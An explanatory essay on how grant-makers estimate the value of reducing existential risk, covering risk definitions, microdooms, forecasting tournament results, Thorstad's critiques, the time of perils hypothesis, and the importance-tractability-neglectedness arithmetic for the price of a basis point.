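# Funding the reduction of existential risk: how grant-makers weigh the size of a problem against the chance that a plan works

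## What does a funder buy when it pays to reduce existential risk?

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or some other event that permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period, often a century. The possible causes discussed most often are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, large asteroids and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A fairly small group of funders tries to make these disasters less likely by paying for research on AI safety, better detection of new diseases, telescopes that track asteroids, and policy work. If a grant works, it slightly lowers the probability of a catastrophe. The funder is paying for that reduction but can't directly check whether it happened.

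The best-known private funder of existential risk reduction is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Pooled funds, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, collect donations from many people and give them to projects chosen by a small committee. Some wealthy individuals give directly, sometimes with advice from charity evaluators such as SoGive. Governments pay for asteroid tracking, disease surveillance and AI security institutes, and AI companies pay for safety research on their own models. Much of the explicit reasoning about such grants comes from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to compare charitable options using evidence and calculation, and from philosophers close to it.

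### Which disasters count

Extinction is the clearest case, but other disasters look about as bad. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. If only extinction counted, the volcano would be the catastrophe, even though most of the damage came with the regime. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) lists three classes of catastrophe besides extinction: humanity never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a form that is irreparably bad, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them.

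Bostrom's definition requires a "permanent" loss of potential, which makes it hard to apply if the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten lives. Under their definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if humanity might still get free. The threshold for a "large" fraction is a matter of choice. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The choice of definition matters to funders because, under the extinction-only definition, a plan to prevent a lasting dictatorship does not reduce existential risk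 at all.

All of this depends on probabilities, but nobody can calculate the chance of a pandemic that ends civilisation from how often such pandemics have happened. Bostrom takes the probability to be roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. In this sense, even an empty cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Funders have little else to work with, but a probability of this kind can change when only the evidence has changed. Greaves uses the dictatorship example again to make this distinction. Discovering that the regime is permanent is terrible news, but the discovery does not cause the loss. Similarly, if a grant pays for an asteroid survey that finds nothing on a collision course, everyone's estimate of the danger falls, though no asteroid has moved. The funder paid for the chance of finding a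 dangerous asteroid in time to deflect it.

### Ten per cent of what?

A cut in risk can be relative, removing a share of the existing risk, or absolute, subtracting a number of percentage points. The two are easy to confuse. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives the example of a "20% reduction", which can mean a fall from 10% to 8% (relative) or from 30% to 10% (absolute).

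If a risk is 1% this century, a relative cut of 10% lowers it to 0.9%, which is an absolute cut of 0.1 percentage points. An absolute cut of 10 percentage points would be a hundred times larger, and is impossible here because there is only one percentage point of risk to remove. The absolute cut equals the relative cut times the starting risk.

Funders measure absolute cuts in risk in small units because realistic cuts are tiny. A basis point, a term borrowed from finance, is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand. A microdoom is one chance in a million, so a hundred microdooms make a basis point. The 10% relative cut above comes to ten basis points, or a thousand microdooms. The blog post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calculates that, with about eight billion people alive, preventing one microdoom of extinction risk saves 8,000 present lives in expectation,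 not counting future generations.

The absolute effect of a given percentage cut in risk depends on how high the risk was to begin with. In a 2017 biosecurity model that Thorstad examines, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion of global spending on biosecurity would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They estimated the starting risk by three methods. At their highest estimate, 2% per century, the cut is two basis points. At their lowest, 1.6 in a million, it is less than a fiftieth of a microdoom. The larger cut is 12,500 times the smaller, for the same spending.

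What a funder buys also depends on the period over which the risk is measured. A constant risk of 1% per century adds up to about 9.6% over ten centuries, and reducing this century's risk by one basis point is different from reducing the risk over the whole future by one basis point.

### The basic equation

Say that the future is worth V more if no existential catastrophe happens than if one does. Without the grant, the probability of catastrophe is p₀, and with the grant it is p₁. The world then stands to lose p₀ × V in expectation without the grant and p₁ × V with it. The difference is the expected value of the grant:

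**expected value of a grant = V × (p₀ − p₁)**

In words, this is the value lost in a catastrophe times the absolute change the grant makes to its probability. Bostrom's best-known calculation has this form. He supposes that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, and multiplies that number by a cut in risk of one millionth of one percentage point (a hundredth of a microdoom) to get a hundred million lives. Thorstad accepts the multiplication but calls the result misleading, because those lives would be spread over a billion years. The cut therefore has to apply to the risk over that whole period, and people alive today have little control over most of that risk.

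The first factor, V, depends on the problem and is the same however good the plan is. The second factor depends on the plan, although it cannot exceed the size of the risk. A popular way of scoring whole problems, by importance, tractability and neglectedness, divides things differently. A bigger danger is not necessarily a better place for a funder's money, but funders can easily assume it is if they use the first factor in place of the second. Two invented grants, each costing $1 million and aimed at an extinction risk, show why this is a mistake.

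| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk this century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the plan works | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Relative cut in the risk if it works | 1% | 5% |
| Expected absolute cut | 1 microdoom | 5 microdooms |

Grant B addresses a danger a hundred times smaller but buys five times as much risk reduction. V doesn't affect this comparison because both plans protect the same future. It would matter if the funder were comparing either grant with, say, malaria nets.

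This result depends heavily on the estimate of plan A's chance of working, though. If that chance were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, the two grants would tie. An experienced grant-maker could easily believe either estimate, and few would claim to be able to tell them apart by intuition.

The term p₀ is the probability in a world without the grant, not the probability before the grant. Risk may rise over a decade in which a grant does a lot of good, because it would have risen further without the grant. A project may also succeed completely while the grant behind it achieves nothing, because another funder would have paid for it. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. In *Shapley values* (2019), the forecaster Nuño Sempere defines it as the value of the world with an agent in it minus the value of the world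 without that agent. Funders also want to know the marginal effect, which is what the next dollar adds to the work already under way. A field that has done a great deal of good so far may have little use for one more grant.

### Why nobody can observe the change

Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise is a general difficulty in statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a person or thing as the difference between the result with the treatment and the result without it. Only one of these results ever happens, which Holland calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". If a pupil takes a new arithmetic course, nobody will ever see how the same pupil would have done on the standard course that year.

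Scientists get around this problem in two ways, according to Holland. They can assume that conditions stay the same between trials, as someone does who flicks a light switch on and off and concludes that it controls the light. Or they can study many cases, treat some of them, and compare the average outcomes of the two groups. Neither method can show whether a grant lowered existential risk, because there is only one world, with no control group, and it does not return to its starting state.

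A funder learns very little about whether its grant worked by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose it thinks the grant is equally likely to have done nothing or to have cut this century's existential risk from 10% to 9.9%, which would be a superb result. Humanity's chance of surviving the century is 90% if the grant did nothing and 90.1% if it worked. If humanity survives, then by Bayes' rule the funder's confidence that the grant worked should rise from 50% to only about 50.03%. A catastrophe would shift its confidence somewhat more, but only down to about 49.75%, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to learn from it.

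A related problem affects estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which rest on how often such events have happened. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) points out that an event that would have left no observers cannot be in any observer's past. Past frequencies therefore understate the likelihood of the disasters that matter most here. For new technologies, there is no long record to correct.

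### What a funder can estimate instead

SoGive commissioned Sempere to work out how funders might judge such grants anyway. He published the result years later as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), which lists ten strategies and gives a verdict on each.

| Strategy | What the funder would do | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Make grants at random and compare results | Impossible | No |
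| Shapley values | Divide credit exactly among all contributors | Even less possible | No |
| Natural experiments | Find similar cases that a near-accident separated | Unlikely | No |
| Direct estimates | Put a number on the cut in risk itself | With effort | Maybe |
| Relative comparisons | Judge how many times better one project is than another | Yes | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs | Count and grade research, policy contacts, training | Yes | Yes |
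| Thresholds | Check whether a project is clearly good or bad enough | Yes | Yes |
| Other funders | Use their grants as a benchmark | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Trust an experienced judge | Yes | In moderation |
| Rubrics | Add up scores on a checklist | Yes | No |

A randomised trial of whether a grant reduces existential risk would need many worlds to compare, so a funder can only run one on a more immediate outcome, such as whether fellowships change young researchers' careers. Natural experiments could provide similar evidence without deliberate randomisation. Sempere suggests comparing applicants who just got into a fellowship with those who just missed. Most projects have too few cases for this, although a fellowship can pool several years of applicants. Even with a clear result about careers, the funder would still not know how much a career affects the risk.

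Shapley values, which come from game theory, address a different problem, which is how to divide credit among several funders. Suppose a project removes ten microdooms and needs money from two funders. Without either one, the project fails, so each has a counterfactual effect of ten, and the two effects add up to twenty. If instead either could have paid for the whole project alone, each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though the project still removes ten microdooms. The Shapley value averages what each funder adds over every order in which the funders could have joined, and in both cases it gives each funder five. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains that the shares always sum to the true total, which guards against double counting when several funders rely on their own counterfactual estimates. But calculating exact shares requires knowing the value of the outcome for every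 possible combination of contributors. Ten contributors make 1,024 combinations, and a funder can observe only one of them. In practice, Sempere recommends a rule of thumb, which is to mark an estimate down in proportion to the number of people whose help the project needs.

Intermediate outputs, such as research papers or meetings with officials, are the most concrete of the substitutes because people can count them and grade their quality. They are harder to use when a funder has to choose between projects with different outputs. The funder can sensibly decide how many good papers equal one useful conversation with a minister only by judging how much each lowers the risk.

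A funder can address that question openly with a direct estimate, by writing down the steps from the grant to a lower risk, giving each a probability, and multiplying. Sempere warns that the result is subjective, that it may not persuade anyone else, and that even the estimator may stop trusting it if they push the method far enough. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* shows how much the estimate can depend on the model. If growth in the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut existential risk by ten percentage points, and each newcomer contributes equally, then one more person removes about 10 microdooms (a 10-in-a-million reduction in risk). A model with diminishing returns gives 49. A third model, in which a tenth of the people account for nine-tenths of the impact, gives an average of 286. The post calls these models "extremely naive", and all of them assume that the risk from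 AI is above 20%. The estimates differ nearly thirtyfold because they rest on different guesses about how effort turns into safety, and no data yet exist to settle which guess is best.

Relative comparisons require less information. Several people say how much more they value one project than another, and an analyst fits their answers onto a common scale. This takes a lot of time and records the participants' intuitions without necessarily explaining them. Thresholds require even less information, because the funder only needs to know whether a project meets its minimum cost-effectiveness.

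In Sempere's account, grant evaluators more often skip all this and rely on expert intuition, without stating the standard a project must meet. He accepts some of this as unavoidable because the tools to replace individual judgment don't yet exist. He is more critical of rubrics, because a project with twice the score may not be twice as valuable. Copying other funders can also leave a good project without money, if two funders each take the other's lack of support as a sign of hidden bad news.

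## How large is the loss that would be avoided?

The importance of a problem is how much good it would do to solve it completely. For an existential risk, that depends on the probability of the catastrophe and the value that would be lost if it happened. Funders estimate the probability by asking people who have thought hard about it, and the value by deciding whose lives count and guessing how many such lives there will be. Informed people's estimates of the probability often differ by a factor of ten or twenty, while their estimates of the value can differ by a factor of a trillion trillion or more.

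### How likely is a catastrophe?

The most thorough attempt to put numbers on these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to change each other's minds. The institute paid bonuses to people who argued persuasively and accurately guessed what others would predict.

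The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. A reader's comment under the announcement compared the superforecasters' medians for particular causes with the guesses in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

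| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 1% | 1 in 6 |

Ord's figures cover more outcomes, since an existential catastrophe can leave survivors, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 300 times for engineered pathogens. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times more likely than an engineered pathogen to end humanity, whereas Ord thought it was about thirty times less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Whether a funder sees more risk to remove in nuclear work or in biosecurity therefore depends on which estimates they use.

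Four months of argument barely changed either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions that will be settled too late to embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

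There are reasons to be wary of both groups. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half of the specialists dropped out before the end. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to alarming ideas. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within two years. When 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their estimates of long-term risk.

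The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates. In a companion survey, members of the public gave risk estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in so many") than when asked for a percentage. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff replied that people who are used to probabilities or have settled views should be less affected by the wording. That seems right, but even an effect far smaller than a millionfold could be much larger than the difference between 1% and 6%.

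Other informed people give higher numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, noted that Ord's total was sixteen times the superforecasters' figure. Its writer had put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33%. Researchers who build AI systems fall in between. The research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of them in 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similar. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that three of the four versions of the question produced a median of about 5% and the other produced 10%. Answers varied widely, and Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

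The newest estimates, from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026, depend on how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2030. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In the other, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the median expert gives a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from AI and 15% from any cause. Experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one so large could happen.

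None of these 2026 figures is a probability of extinction. To estimate one, a funder has to guess what share of such catastrophes would kill everybody or leave survivors who never recover. The two medians from the 2022 tournament implied a share of roughly a third for the specialists and a ninth for the superforecasters.

### How many lives are at stake?

Cutting the risk of extinction by one basis point saves, in expectation, the lives of 800,000 people alive today. A funder might also count the next few generations, a case that the research organisation Rethink Priorities has modelled. If about ten billion people are born over the next century, including them raises the figure to 1.8 million.

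Counting everyone who might ever live makes the estimated loss much larger. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) multiply the number of people that a region of space could support in each century by the number of centuries that humanity might live there. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives comes from the same kind of calculation, but assumes a smaller population living on Earth for much longer. Thorstad collects these totals, and dividing each by ten thousand gives the number of lives that a one-basis-point reduction in risk would save.

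| Who counts | Lives at stake | Lives per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 800,000 |
| People alive now and born in the next century | 18 billion | 1.8 million |
| Humanity on Earth for a million years (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 10 billion |
| Humanity on Earth for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 1 trillion |
| Humanity throughout the Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁷ | 10²³ |
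| Humanity throughout the Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁶ | 10³² |

The choice between these rows is partly ethical. Some philosophers hold that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself, which would remove most of the value from the lower rows. Others give less weight to people who live further in the future. But the lower rows also make the factual assumption that humanity, if it escapes this century's danger, will survive for the whole period described. A funder can doubt this assumption while accepting that every future life matters equally.

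### If the danger never goes away

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, turns this doubt into an argument. He begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of getting through this century, (1 − r)² of getting through the next one as well, and so on. Adding up the value of all those centuries, each weighted by the chance of reaching its end, gives the expected value of the future:

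**W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose an intervention removes all of this century's risk but doesn't change the risk in later centuries. Humanity is then certain to get this century's value, v, and to enter the next century with the same prospects as before, which are worth W. The total is v + W, compared with W without the intervention, so the gain is v, whatever r is.

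Halving this century's risk is worth v/2 however large the risk is, so a cut from 20% to 10% is worth the same as a cut from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove this century, but the people who survive will probably die out sooner afterwards, and the two effects cancel.

For a cut of fixed size, such as a basis point, a high background risk makes the work less valuable. In this model, V, the value lost in a catastrophe in the basic equation for the value of a grant, equals v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the background risk. At ten billion lives per century, a cut of one basis point saves 100 million lives if r is 1%, and five million if r is 20%. Five million is still about six times the benefit to people now alive. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes, and he thinks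 people who believe the risk is high have the most trouble defending that claim.

Later centuries might be better or more populous than this one, which would make reducing risk more valuable, but often by less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If it grows with the square of that number, the same reduction is worth 4.5v. Under squared growth, removing a tenth of the risk is worth nearly 50,000v if the risk is only 0.2% per century, so here too the benefit is much larger for people who think the risk is low. Faster growth would raise the value further, but Thorstad doubts that it can last. If income per person kept rising by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

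An intervention such as a lasting international institution might also reduce the risk in every future century. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of v, and even permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45v. A funder would have to be very optimistic to expect a grant to achieve either.

### A time of perils

The usual reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which people often credit to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now because humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it, but that if humanity survives this period, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

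This changes the result completely. Let the risk be r this century and s in every later century. Reaching the end of this century is then worth v/s, because the low risk determines how long the future lasts. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of getting there from 1 − r to 1:

**gain from removing all of this century's risk = r × v/s = rv/s**

With r at 20% and s at 0.1%, the gain is 200v instead of v. In this case, a higher present risk makes the work more valuable, as most people would expect.

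The reply works only if the dangerous period is short, because anyone who survives this century still has to survive the rest of that period. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, for dangerous periods of different lengths. The column for one century comes from the formula above.

| Risk in each later century | 1 century of danger | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
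|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

If the danger never ended, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. He compares the two situations to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens this weekend, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

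Thorstad examines three explanations for why the risk should fall and finds none of them strong enough. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares civilisation to a young person who may grow up to be more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how this would happen quickly or how it would reduce the risk so much. He takes unity as a test case. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so if all countries merged into one global actor, the number of people whose safety each of those governments cares about would grow less than sevenfold. For the United States, with about 4%, it would grow about 25-fold. That could give governments a stronger reason to act, but it falls well short of the reduction in risk that the hypothesis requires.

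Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) offers an economic explanation, adapted from a standard model of growth. In his model, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions they do this fast enough to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but he has several doubts. People who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology, not consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The result also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but countries have an incentive to leave global safety to each other, and the people who worry most about existential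 risk complain that the world has badly neglected it.

The last explanation is space settlement, since a disaster on one planet would spare people on another. Settlement would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century. It would protect less well against an engineered disease that travels with passengers, or a hostile AI system that can also reach Mars. Settling other star systems would offer better protection, but it would take far too long to end the danger soon.

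I don't think these objections settle the question against the time of perils, for two reasons.

The hypothesis matters even to a funder who thinks it is probably false. If a funder sees a 10% chance that the risk will fall from 20% to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20%, they should value removing this century's risk at about 21v. At a 1% chance, the figure is still 3v. The hypothesis accounts for most of this value unless its probability is below about one in 200, and doubts about the mechanism don't obviously justify a probability that low.

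The other reason is that Thorstad sets aside, for lack of space, the explanation that matters most to a funder of AI safety. Advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. If that happened this century, the first column of the table would apply. But that entity could also be a permanent dictatorship, which itself counts as an existential catastrophe, so a low later risk would not guarantee a future worth having.

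### How long and how many?

Even a fall in risk after a time of perils doesn't by itself justify the largest estimates of future lives. At a later risk of 0.1% per century, humanity can expect to last about a thousand centuries, but Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives assumes ten million. Humanity could expect to survive for most of that period only if the later risk were about one in ten million per century or lower.

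As Thorstad objects, Bostrom's cut of one in a hundred million applies to cumulative risk (over the whole future), not period risk (within one century). Achieving it would require an enormous cut in period risk. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million. Many people who find Bostrom's argument persuasive put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher.

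The biosecurity model of Millett and Snyder-Beattie shows how much these choices matter. They assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if no biological catastrophe occurred. At their highest estimate of the risk, their $250 billion programme saves a year of life for 12.5 cents. Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to $50 because many of the people saved from a pandemic die of something else. If the programme also reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost reaches $250. He compares these figures with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. But his corrections assume that the danger stays constant, so someone who believes in the time of perils would reject the $50 and $250 figures.

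His remaining objection is about population. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many people a place could support, whereas demographers try to predict how many will be born. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrink. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears extended the trend and found that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Reducing the risk by one basis point would then save two to three million future lives, close to the figure for a funder who counts only the next few generations.

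The trend could reverse if groups that have many children became a larger share of the population, or if technology made raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. His argument is a fair criticism of people who treat a full planet as the cautious assumption. But the projection extends a decades-old trend for two thousand years, and it leaves out digital minds, whose numbers need not depend on human birth rates. A funder who gave a 1% chance to Greaves and MacAskill's million years on Earth would expect a trillion future lives from that possibility alone.

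The speed of expansion also matters. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that starts settling the stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, a long-term project beats a good global health programme as long as the risk of extinction stays below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad points out that settlers usually fill one place before they leave for another. If each new planet takes a thousand years to fill, the frontier moves at a two-hundredth of the speed of light, and the threshold falls to about 0.145% per century.

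### How good would the surviving future be?

So far, every surviving century has counted as worth having, with its value depending mostly on how many people live in it. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, looks at quality instead. Its model multiplies two quantities:

**expected value of the future ≈ S × F**

S, for surviving, is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of the best future that could realistically happen. The model leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries because it treats that chance as beyond anyone's influence today. This makes the model useful for comparing work on survival with work on flourishing, but it does not answer Thorstad's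 question about absolute value.

Suppose that S is 80% and F is 10%. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, to the value of the future. Raising F by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, eight times as much. The gap is larger if each shortfall is cut by the same proportion. Survival is 20 percentage points short of 100% and flourishing is 90 short, so removing 1% of the shortfall in flourishing adds 36 times as much value as removing 1% of the shortfall in survival. Under other values of S and F that Forethought considers reasonable, this ratio ranges from 1.9 to 9,801, and the group settles on roughly 100.

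The ratio is sensitive to both quantities. With F at 10%, the ratio rises from 36 to 891 when S increases from 80% to 99%. With S at 80%, it falls to 4 if the typical surviving future is half as good as the best one (F = 50%), and rises to 396 if it is a hundredth as good (F = 1%). F is probably harder to estimate than S, because people disagree about what makes a future good, and no forecasting tournament could resolve that disagreement.

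Forethought also argues that survival may be worth less in the cases where a grant secures it. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But if a grant prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was the badly run one, and the expected value of the future it saved is only 1.9%. These numbers are invented, and Forethought mentions that risk might instead be higher where the future is worth more. Still, a funder who multiplies the average value of the future by a cut in risk is assuming that the two are uncorrelated.

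The main objection to working on flourishing is that it is harder to influence, and Forethought accepts much of this objection. A foundation can pay for protective equipment or research on AI safety without anyone's permission. Better rules for the treatment of AI systems or the ownership of resources in space need governments to agree, and perhaps to act against the interests of the people they represent. Some of these questions may not arise until AI is far more advanced, by which time early work could turn out to be irrelevant. A better distant future also lacks the public demand that safety has. Americans' willingness to pay for their own safety implies that the country should spend over a trillion dollars to remove a 0.1 percentage point risk of killing everyone in it.

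Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these differences roughly cancel. Taken literally, these guesses would leave flourishing ahead by its hundredfold advantage in scale. Forethought concludes only that flourishing and survival deserve comparable priority, which is sensible because the tractability figure is so uncertain. It points out that AI safety looked nearly hopeless a decade ago, with hardly any organisations to fund, and became tractable after years of basic research.

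The line between the two kinds of work also depends on how survival is defined. Forethought counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. A lasting dictatorship that kept 5% of the best possible value would count as survival with poor flourishing, although it could be an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition.

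## How does the size of a problem become the value of an extra dollar?

A funder who knows how much is at stake still doesn't know what its own money would add. The usual way to estimate this is the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework, which combines the size of the problem, or its importance, with two other factors. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little others already spend on it.

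### From a checklist to a formula

The framework began as rules of thumb at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In *Strategic cause selection*, Karnofsky (2012) observed that most large foundations choose causes "from the heart" and only then think hard about strategy and grantees. He guessed that the choice of cause explains most of the difference in how much good philanthropists do. He looked for causes with a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, and too few customers, voters or strong foundations able to close it.

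That same month, GiveWell said it considered both a cause's "potential impact" and whether other philanthropists were underinvesting in it. Of the 82 foundations its staff had examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other global catastrophic risk apart from climate change. GiveWell made such risks a priority, although it worried that it would be hard to tell whether projects to reduce them succeeded.

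By 2014 the list had its present three criteria. GiveWell's *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas* defines importance as the benefit of a small, medium or large policy victory, tractability as the chance of winning one, and crowdedness as how much advocacy already pushes in the same direction. The staff thought they could sort causes into about three grades of importance and three of tractability, and they looked for causes that stood out on one criterion without doing badly on the others. They did not multiply the criteria together. They also noticed that the criteria overlap, since picturing a "large victory" requires some sense of what is possible, and a gap in existing efforts is itself a reason to expect progress.

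The GiveWell team behind this work became Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* still treats the criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness, but over the past decade the foundation has given more weight to importance and less to tractability. Its staff found that a field that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, borrowed the three factors from GiveWell. Its *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* advised readers to start with a qualitative comparison, because hardly any data existed on what extra resources achieve in different causes. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* later redefined tractability as the percentage of the problem that people expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. A doubling might remove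 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only 1% where it is slow.

With that definition, the three factors become ratios that multiply together:

**(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars) = good done ÷ extra dollars**

Multiplying the fractions cancels the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar does.

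An extra dollar can do more good on a smaller problem if that problem receives much less funding. Coefficient Giving notes that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives roughly a hundred times as much research funding. If importance is measured by deaths, and doubling research funding would solve the same share of each problem, an extra dollar does about twelve times as much good against tuberculosis as against cancer.

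### The price of a basis point

The same arithmetic gives a price for reducing existential risk. Suppose that solving a problem completely would remove 100 basis points of risk, that funders have spent $500 million on it so far, and that doubling this total would solve 10% of the problem. A new funder is considering adding $5 million.

The extra money raises total spending by 1%. One might expect it to solve 1% of what a doubling would solve, or 0.1% of the problem. But if the best opportunities go first, the early dollars in a doubling achieve more than the late ones. The standard assumption is that every doubling solves the same share, which makes progress proportional to the logarithm of total spending:

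**share solved = 10% × log₂(505 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.14%**

That share of 100 basis points is 0.14 basis points, so the funder pays about $35 million per basis point. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time by a factor of ten.

| Change from the original case | Risk removed by $5 million | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 basis points | $35 million |
| Solving the problem removes 10 basis points | 0.014 | $350 million |
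| A doubling solves 1% | 0.014 | $350 million |
| Funders have already spent $5 billion | 0.014 | $350 million |
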